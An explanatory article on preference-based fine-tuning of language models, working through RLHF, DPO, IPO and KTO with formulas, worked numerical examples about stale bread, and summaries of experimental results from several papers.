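# Direct Preference Optimisation and KTO: How Preference-Based Fine-Tuning Works and Where Its Data Runs Short

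## What is preference-based fine-tuning?

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a generative AI model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, on judgements of outputs, such as that one answer is better than another or that a picture is good or bad. It usually comes after the model has learned to imitate large amounts of text or images. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Direct preference optimisation (DPO, 2023) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO, 2024) are simpler methods that train the model directly on the judgements. All three depend on labelled judgements, which are slow and costly to collect, and much later research has looked for substitutes.

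### How a language model assigns a probability to an answer

These methods first took hold in language models. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate an answer, the software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of the probabilities of its tokens:

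$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer of T tokens, and y with the subscript <t means the tokens before position t. The symbol π stands for the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. The policy gives a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt.

Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Multiplying these gives the answer a probability of 0.1. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and 200 tokens at 0.5 each give a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In the three-token example, the sum is −0.69 − 0.92 − 0.69 = −2.30, the natural logarithm of 0.1.

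Logarithms also make it easy to compare two models on the same answer. If a model gave an answer probability 0.1 before training and 0.2 after it, subtracting the first log-probability from the second gives ln 2, or about 0.69. The difference is positive if training made the answer more likely and negative if it made the answer less likely. DPO and KTO both use this difference.

### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and the limits of copying

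Training starts with pretraining on a very large body of text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes this as self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the text itself and nobody has to label it. A chatbot's underlying model learns to predict the next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of the token that follows.

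The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and then Italy. This is a likely continuation because text on the web includes lists of quiz questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this by training the model to reproduce example answers, so that it learns to respond in the form of an answer. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the same as in pretraining, but it usually counts only the tokens of the answer, not those of the prompt. The examples may come from people or from other models. About 10,000 examples were typical in 2022, according to Lambert, while Tülu 3, an openly documented 2024 model from the Allen Institute for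 AI, used about a million, most of them synthetic.

SFT does not compare answers. For example, when asked why bread goes stale, a model could plausibly answer that the starch in the crumb slowly recrystallises and turns firm. It could also answer that the bread dries out, which sounds just as reasonable but is not the main cause. If the training set contains the starch answer, SFT makes that answer more likely. But it gives the model no example of an answer to avoid, and the drying answer may also become more likely because the two share the same style and much of their wording.

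Imitating people in general has a related problem. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A language model should be able to recognise the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Training has to select the desired behaviour from everything the model has absorbed, and a judgement between answers does that more directly than another example to copy. Judging is also often easier than writing, because a person who could not write a good answer can frequently pick the better of two.

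### RLHF in three steps

Researchers first used reinforcement learning from human preferences on simulated robots and Atari games, then on language models from 2019. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that became standard, which OpenAI used to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs.

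In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the team trained GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the starting point for the policy, and a frozen copy is the reference model against which later changes are measured.

**Reward model.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several answers from best to worst. The team then trained a second language model, modified to output a single number instead of text, to predict these rankings. That number is the reward, written r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x.

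A ranking contains no numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one output to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the starch answer has reward 2 and the drying answer has reward 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. So the formula predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the starch answer. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

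Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where "chosen" is the output that the labeller preferred. With the rewards above, the loss is 0.31. If the reward model had scored the two answers the other way round, the loss would be 1.31, and training would change the model's parameters more.

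The assumption is convenient, but it leaves out some features of real preferences. It gives each answer one score, but Lambert notes that measured preferences may not be transitive. People may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern. The strength of a preference is also often lost. Some early projects had labellers mark how much better one answer was on an eight-point scale, then reduced the mark to better or worse before training.

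**Reinforcement learning.** In the last step the policy generates answers to new prompts, about 31,000 in the case of InstructGPT, and the reward model scores them in place of a person. The aim is a policy whose answers earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

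The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's answers over the prompts in the set D. The right-hand term is a penalty on the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(\ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

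The divergence is the average difference between the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities for answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when the policy puts a lot of probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The setting β (beta) controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model.

To see the effect of beta, suppose only two answers exist, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The last two columns show the value of the whole objective for three policies.

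| Probability of the better answer | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

The 80% policy is the best of the three when beta is 1, but always giving the better answer is best when beta is 0.1.

Training penalises the policy for moving even when the reward is going up, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on outputs unlike those in its training data. Without the penalty, the policy can end up producing strange text that happens to score well. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since the policy may otherwise collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

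Ordinary training cannot optimise this objective directly. The average reward depends on text that the policy itself samples, and picking discrete tokens interrupts the chain of derivatives that ordinary training follows. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in early RLHF, works by trial and error:

1. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the software subtracts the KL penalty.
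3. Another network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the answer onwards.
4. Where an answer turns out better than the estimate, PPO makes its tokens more likely, and where it turns out worse, less likely.
5. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value on any one batch.

The method worked well for InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. These were largely the people whose judgements had shaped the model, but Ouyang and colleagues found about the same preference among labellers who had supplied no training data. Scores fell on some standard language benchmarks, though mixing pretraining text back into the last step made the drop much smaller.

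### Why RLHF is expensive

PPO in its full form uses four large models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. It trains two of them, the policy and the value model, which takes more memory than just running them. Some later algorithms save memory by removing the value model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

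Sampling also takes a lot of time. SFT uses existing answers, while reinforcement learning has to generate new ones, token by token, throughout the run. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) name this as the main reason RLHF is slow. They also describe RLHF as quite unstable in practice, especially when training is spread over many machines. A run that goes wrong has to start again with different settings.

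In the account that Lambert reproduces, a full search over DPO learning rates for Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters from late 2025, took about 18 hours, with 64 processors per run. The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and the developers later continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 processors, or roughly 113,000 processor-hours. The comparison is loose because the longer run used rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer is correct, rather than from a model of human preferences, although both kinds of reinforcement learning generate answers during training.

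Reinforcement learning with automatic checks has become a large part of training since 2024, and preference-based fine-tuning is now one stage among several. In Olmo 3, DPO came after SFT and before reinforcement learning. In the November 2026 edition, Lambert reports that DPO and its relatives are still widely used in leading models because they are simple to run.

### The data that DPO and KTO take

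DPO trains on preference pairs. Each pair contains two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as preferred (chosen) and the other as dispreferred (rejected). DPO has the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF, but rearranging the mathematics lets it train the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

KTO uses single outputs, each labelled desirable or undesirable. Its loss function draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.

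A record for DPO could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Why does bread go stale? |
| Chosen | The starch in the crumb slowly recrystallises, which makes the bread firm. A fridge speeds this up. |
| Rejected | The water in the bread evaporates, so it dries out. Keep it in the fridge to slow this down. |

A record for KTO holds one output and its label, which is what a thumbs-down button in a chat application collects:

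| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Why does bread go stale? |
| Output | The water in the bread evaporates, so it dries out. Keep it in the fridge to slow this down. |
| Label | Undesirable |

Anyone with a preference pair can split it into two KTO records by labelling the chosen output desirable and the rejected one undesirable. Turning a KTO record into a preference pair requires a second output for the same prompt, and a user who presses thumbs-down has usually seen only one.

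## How does DPO learn from pairs of answers?

The last step of RLHF uses reinforcement learning to search for a policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective, which DPO shares. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known formula that gives the best policy under this objective for any reward function. Rearranging the formula gives the reward for which a given policy is best. Putting that reward into the Bradley-Terry model produces a loss that contains only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the answers.

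### The best policy for a given reward

Take any reward function r and a prompt x. The policy that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Dividing by the partition function Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

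To see why no other policy does better, solve the formula for r(x, y) and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt, the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

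In the example from the account of RLHF, two answers had rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gave each a probability of 50%. With beta at 1, the formula multiplies the better answer's 0.5 by e, which gives 1.36, and leaves the other at 0.5. Dividing 1.36 by the total of 1.86 gives 0.73, so the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. This policy scores 0.62 on the objective, slightly above the 0.61 of the 80% policy. With beta at 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the best policy almost always gives the better answer.

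With real answers, nobody can compute Z(x). If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens, and the sum includes all of them. The formula is therefore of little direct use for finding a policy. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearranged it to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

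### Why the two answers must share a prompt

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. When both answers respond to the same prompt, the term β log Z(x) is the same in both rewards, and subtraction removes it:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

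Here y_w is the preferred answer (the winner) and y_l is the dispreferred one (the loser). Everything left in the formula is easy to compute.

This cancellation is why DPO needs pairs of answers to the same prompt. If the answers came from different prompts, the difference would still include β log Z for one prompt minus β log Z for the other, which nobody could calculate.

Leaving out the β log Z(x) term would give the wrong rewards. Suppose every answer to a question about bread has reward 2, and every answer to a question about tax has reward 0. All the answers to a given question are equally good, so the best policy is the same as the reference model and every log-ratio is zero. The 2-point difference in reward between the two questions therefore comes entirely from β log Z(x). A log-ratio measures how good an answer is compared with other answers to the same prompt, so it cannot be used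 on its own to compare answers to different prompts.

The rest is ordinary curve fitting. DPO replaces the unknown best policy π* with the model in training, and adjusts its parameters θ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

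Here s is an answer's log-ratio, and the average is over the pairs in the dataset. This is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with the reward replaced by beta times the log-ratio, called the implicit reward. The margin is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that this substitution does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. For every reward function, there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from that function by an amount that depends only on the prompt. This difference does not change the predicted preferences or the best policy. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two answers.

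DPO inherits the limits of the Bradley-Terry model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that these limits go beyond circular preferences. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each reward difference is 1, so the difference between A and C must be 2. Bradley-Terry then predicts that 88% will choose A over C. If the real figure is 75%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though everyone could agree on the order. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model does not remove this error, because the error comes from giving each answer a single score.

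### One pair, before and after training

For each pair, the software computes the log-probability of each answer under the policy and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so the software can compute and store its values before training starts.

Suppose the pair is the two answers about stale bread and beta is 0.1. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, which gives the starch answer a log-probability of −40 and the drying answer −42. After some training, the policy gives them −38 and −45.

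| Answer | Reference model | Policy after training | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starch (preferred) | −40 | −38 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Drying (dispreferred) | −42 | −45 | −3 | −0.3 |

Before training, both log-ratios were zero, so the margin was zero, the predicted chance of preferring the starch answer was 50%, and the loss was −log 0.5, or 0.693. Afterwards, the margin is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The predicted chance is σ(0.5), or about 62%, and the loss is about 0.474.

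The gradient gives the direction and size of each update:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The part in the inner brackets pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the other's down. The factor σ(−margin) weights the pair by the probability of the wrong choice under the current implicit rewards. In the example, this weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.38, so the pair now has less influence on training. A pair with a margin of −2, where the implicit rewards are clearly in the wrong order, would have a weight of 0.88.

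The weight also stops training from pushing down dispreferred answers at full strength indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, an older method that raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of dispreferred ones without this weight. On a summarisation task, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times. They left the method out of their larger comparisons because its output was mostly meaningless.

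The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the preferred answer's log-probability had gone from −40 to −42 and the rejected answer's from −42 to −49, the margin would still be 0.5, even though the preferred answer would have become less likely. This is a known problem in practice.

### What beta and the reference model do

In theory, beta sets how far the policy has to move to reflect a preference. If one answer's reward is 1 point higher than the other's, their log-ratios should differ by 1/beta, which is 10 when beta is 0.1 and 2 when beta is 0.5. A small beta therefore allows the policy to move far from the reference model, as in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries.

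However, DPO has no separate KL penalty. Beta and the reference model act only through the loss, and beta also multiplies the gradient. To test the effect, Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model at several values of beta with a fixed learning rate, the setting that scales every update. The policy moved furthest at an intermediate value of beta. The KL divergence reached 0.83 per token with beta at 0.002, then dropped to 0.54 at 0.01. At the smallest value, 0.0005, the updates were so weak that the policy hardly moved.

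These runs used plain gradient descent. Optimisers that rescale the updates, such as AdamW, hide much of the effect, but Kruzhilov still found it with AdamW when beta was very small.

It also makes the loss unreliable for comparing runs. The margin is beta times the gap between the log-ratios, so a gap of 5 with beta at 0.1 gives the same loss as a gap of 10 with beta at 0.05. In one comparison, two runs had nearly identical losses on held-out data, but one had moved about three times as far from the reference model. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, differed by about 14 percentage points. Dividing the loss by beta and shifting it to start at zero makes the values comparable without changing which policy is best. This is a clearer way to set up training, but Kruzhilov does not present it as better than DPO with a well-chosen learning rate.

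The reference model is normally the SFT model, ideally the one that produced the answers in the dataset. When that model is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune another model on the preferred answers and use the result as the reference. This makes the reference model's output more like the answers in the pairs.

Because DPO measures progress against a reference model, a pair's weight can shrink while the policy still favours the dispreferred answer. Suppose beta is 1 and the reference model favours the dispreferred answer by 3 in log-probability. If training cuts that lead to 1, the margin is 2 and the weight falls to 0.12, but the policy is still e, or about 2.7, times as likely to produce the dispreferred answer as the preferred one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*.

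They measured how often the reference model favours the rejected answer in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Even a reference model that had already gone through preference training did so on about 45% of pairs. Their remedy treats the reference model as neutral on those pairs and leaves the others unchanged. On two chat benchmarks, it improved on DPO's scores by an average of 41% in relative terms, so a win rate of 20% would become about 28%.

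### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. These are small by current standards, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

**Film reviews.** The model was given the first few words of a film review and had to continue it in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labelled the training pairs, six for each of 25,000 openings. The experiment could therefore measure both quantities in the objective exactly, the reward a policy earns and its KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO earned the most reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores. Since DPO and PPO share an objective, this result suggests that DPO optimised it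 better, at least on a simple task with clean labels.

The models were trained on human comparisons from an earlier project and then summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones that people had written. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of zero, PPO's best setting. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. PPO's results fell sharply at higher temperatures, while DPO's were steadier. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone improved little on the SFT model, so DPO's gain did not come just from training on better examples.

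The team also had both models summarise news articles, which were not in either model's preference training data. DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

The third task was dialogue, using Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two replies with the one a person preferred marked. GPT-4 was again the judge. Among the methods that didn't need heavy computation at the time of use, only DPO improved on the dataset's preferred replies. It did about as well as generating 128 replies and letting a reward model pick the best.

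The dialogue results give little direct evidence about PPO. The team tried a publicly available model trained with PPO but could not get it to do better than Pythia-2.8B, the untuned model from which they had trained their own DPO model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. Later comparisons with PPO have used larger models and more careful tuning.

Because the results relied heavily on GPT-4's judgements, the researchers checked them against human ones. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary covered the important points better, because it tended to favour longer and more repetitive summaries. A prompt that also asked for concision raised the figure to 54%, enough to put DPO ahead, and the researchers used this prompt for their main results. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often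 as people agreed with each other.

GPT-4's individual verdicts could also be wrong. For the question "what is 7 plus 2", DPO's model gave the right answer, followed by a long and partly invented explanation. The reply in the dataset was "11", which is incorrect, but GPT-4 chose it as direct and accurate.

### When a preference only ever goes one way

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) raised the main theoretical objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The objection concerns pairs for which the data contain only one verdict.

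Suppose 80% of people would prefer the starch answer to the drying answer. The margin that predicts this is ln 4, or about 1.39, which corresponds to a gap of about 14 between the log-ratios when beta is 0.1. But if only one person has judged the pair, the preference in the data is 100%, which no finite margin predicts. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum, so the best fit gives the drying answer a probability of zero.

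A larger beta does not prevent this. It lets a smaller gap produce the same margin, but the ideal margin is still infinite. In Azar and colleagues' mathematical analysis, the KL restraint weakens as the observed preferences approach certainty, and it has no effect on the final result when a preference is certain.

RLHF starts from the same data and the same Bradley-Terry model, so in principle it has the same problem. Azar and colleagues argue that the reward model partly protects RLHF in practice, because it fits the data imperfectly and assigns finite rewards, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

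Two things limit the problem in real DPO training. First, the weight on a pair shrinks as its margin grows. With beta at 0.1 and a gap of 50, the weight is below 0.01. Second, training usually stops long before the loss gets close to zero, and Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early can act as a restraint. The amount of restraint then depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as beta.

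In effect, RLHF and DPO maximise the log-odds of being preferred, which have no upper limit. Raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. The alternative from Azar and colleagues maximises the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. They called it identity preference optimisation (IPO), after the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged.

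Its loss is a squared distance from a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The setting τ (tau) has the role of beta. With τ at 0.1 the target is 5, which is exactly the gap in the bread example. IPO would therefore stop there, while DPO would continue to widen the gap:

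| Gap between the log-ratios | DPO loss (β = 0.1) | IPO loss (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 25 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 2,025 |

The two losses can be compared by the direction in which they change, but not by size. DPO's loss falls all the way down the table, while IPO's rises again once the gap exceeds 5.

When there are only two possible answers, the reference model gives them equal probability and one is always preferred, the best IPO policy picks the preferred answer 62% of the time if τ is 1 and 99% if τ is 0.1. The best DPO policy always picks it, at any setting.

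Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in small simulations with three or four possible answers. In one, DPO ended up always giving the answer that had won all its comparisons, however strong the restraint was meant to be, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as τ increased. In another simulation, one answer beat each of the other three 75% of the time, but DPO with a weak restraint favoured a different answer that beat a single rival 99% of the time. IPO chose the first answer. The simulations involved no language models, so they don't show how much the problem matters in practice.

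Later work has found limits in IPO too. IPO controls the gap between two answers, but not the probability of either one. In the earlier example, where the log-probabilities of both bread answers fell to −42 and −49, the gap was also 5, so the IPO loss would be zero. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this criticism and concludes that the KL restraint can fail in IPO too, because the data almost never contain enough comparisons to determine a single best policy. In a small example from an appendix by Azar and colleagues, the data cover only two of three possible answers, and infinitely many policies reach the lowest loss.

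*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out a drawback of the fixed target, which is that it applies equally to every pair, whether the preferred answer is far better or only slightly so. Compared with DPO, this strengthens the training signal when the two answers are close in quality and weakens it when one is clearly better.

Theorists also build on IPO, partly because its best policy has an exact formula that does not rely on the Bradley-Terry model. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), Calandriello and colleagues showed in 2024 that training with IPO on fresh comparisons of the model's own answers amounts to a game that the model plays against itself. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy alone.

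*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) provides the best practical evidence for ordinary training on a fixed set of pairs. It compares eight methods, including DPO and IPO, mainly on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, with at least six values of beta and four learning rates tried for each method. After this tuning, every alternative did about as well as DPO or worse, and many advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared.

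Losses that compare the two answers with each other, as DPO and IPO do, generally worked better than losses that score each answer separately, and this choice mattered most. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test the remedy for premature satisfaction, but their results are a reason to be cautious about its 41% gain until someone repeats it with equally careful tuning. The results also suggest that the unlimited margin in DPO's loss does little harm in short, well-tuned training runs.

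## How does KTO learn from single good-or-bad labels?

DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, but a KTO record has only one, so KTO needs another baseline to judge it against. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the idea for this baseline from prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the theory in 1979 and extended it in 1992.

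KTO uses single labels because they are easier to collect than comparisons. Ethayarajh, in *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, gives the example of a company that would need a professional to decide which of two outputs better judges the state of the Italian economy. But companies already have records of customer interactions, and can mark each one as desirable if it led to a sale and undesirable if it did not.

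### Gains and losses in prospect theory

Suppose a gamble pays $100 with a probability of 80% and costs $100 otherwise. It is worth $60 on average, but most people would give it up for much less. Prospect theory explains this with a value function, which converts an outcome z into the value that a person attaches to it:

$$v(z) = d^{\,\alpha} \ \text{ for a gain}, \qquad v(z) = -\lambda\, d^{\,\alpha} \ \text{ for a loss}, \qquad d = |z - z_0|$$

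Here z₀ is the reference point, often what the person already has, and d is the outcome's distance from it. Outcomes above z₀ count as gains and those below it as losses. An exponent α below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity, so each further dollar matters less than the one before. A λ above 1 produces loss aversion, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The median values in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments were 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ.

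With these numbers, winning $100 has a value of about 58 and winning $200 about 106, which is less than twice as much. Losing $100 has a value of about −129. The whole gamble has a value of about 20, the same as a certain gain of $30, so a typical person would accept $30 instead of playing.

This calculation uses the probabilities without adjusting them. The full theory also applies a weighting function to them, because people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events. KTO leaves this function out, on the grounds that people never see the full range of a language model's probabilities.

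### The value function and the loss

KTO replaces the sum of money with the answer's log-ratio, s, which measures how much more likely the policy makes the answer than the reference model does. Training is meant to push s above the reference point for desirable answers and below it for undesirable ones.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed the curve. The exponent in the original formula made training numerically unstable, so they used the logistic function σ instead. It is steepest at the reference point and flattens out in both directions, which preserves diminishing sensitivity. Two weights, λ_D for desirable answers and λ_U for undesirable ones, take the place of the loss-aversion factor:

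$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_\theta(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - s_\theta(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

In the loss, λ_y is whichever of the two weights matches the label, and its only purpose is to keep the loss from becoming negative. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, a 2026 paper on training models that write code, builds on this formula.

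KTO's implicit reward is the log-ratio without DPO's factor of beta. Beta instead appears in the value function, where it sets how soon the curve flattens out. In practice, it has a similar effect to beta in DPO.

This example uses the two answers about stale bread, whose log-ratios after DPO training were +2 and −3. Beta is 0.1, the reference point is 1 and both weights are 1.

| Answer | Label | Log-ratio | Calculation | Value | Loss |
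|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starch | Desirable | +2 | σ(0.1 × (2 − 1)) = σ(0.1) | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Drying | Undesirable | −3 | σ(0.1 × (1 + 3)) = σ(0.4) | 0.599 | 0.401 |

Before training, the log-ratios and the reference point are all zero, so every answer starts with a loss of 0.5. Both losses have since fallen. The undesirable answer has the lower loss because its log-ratio is 4 below the reference point, while the desirable answer's is 1 above it. The calculation for one answer does not use the other's log-ratio, so the two answers could have come from different prompts.

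### Where the reference point comes from

In principle, the reference point is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. A proper estimate would require sampling new answers from the policy throughout training, the slow step that DPO and KTO are meant to avoid. KTO therefore makes a rough estimate from the answers already in the batch, the small group of records the software processes together.

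The software pairs each prompt with the next prompt's answer, and the last prompt with the first answer. It calculates the log-ratio of each mismatched answer and takes the average. If the average is negative, the software uses zero, because a KL divergence cannot be negative. For a batch of m records, this gives

$$\hat{z}_0 = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1$$

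For example, a batch might contain questions about stale bread, leap years and kettles. The software pairs the bread question with the leap-year answer, the leap-year question with the kettle answer and the kettle question with the bread answer. If the log-ratios for these pairs are 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5, their average, 1.0, is the reference point for all three records.

These mismatched pairs set a baseline and are not negative examples. KTO treats the reference point as a fixed number when it calculates an update, so the pairs do not directly raise or lower any probability. KTO therefore does not train the model to avoid talking about leap years when someone asks about bread.

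Using each answer with its own prompt would save a step but make a poor baseline. People often select the answers in a dataset because they are especially good or bad, so their log-ratios tend to be unusually large. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatched estimate is also biased, but argue that people's baselines are biased too, towards whatever they have judged recently.

The reference point stops a general rise in probabilities from counting as progress. Suppose further training raises the starch answer's log-ratio from 2 to 4 but also raises the reference point, the average for mismatched answers, from 1 to 3. The starch answer is still 1 above the reference point, so its loss is still 0.475. Because each update treats the reference point as fixed, it affects how strongly a record pushes the model but not the direction of the push.

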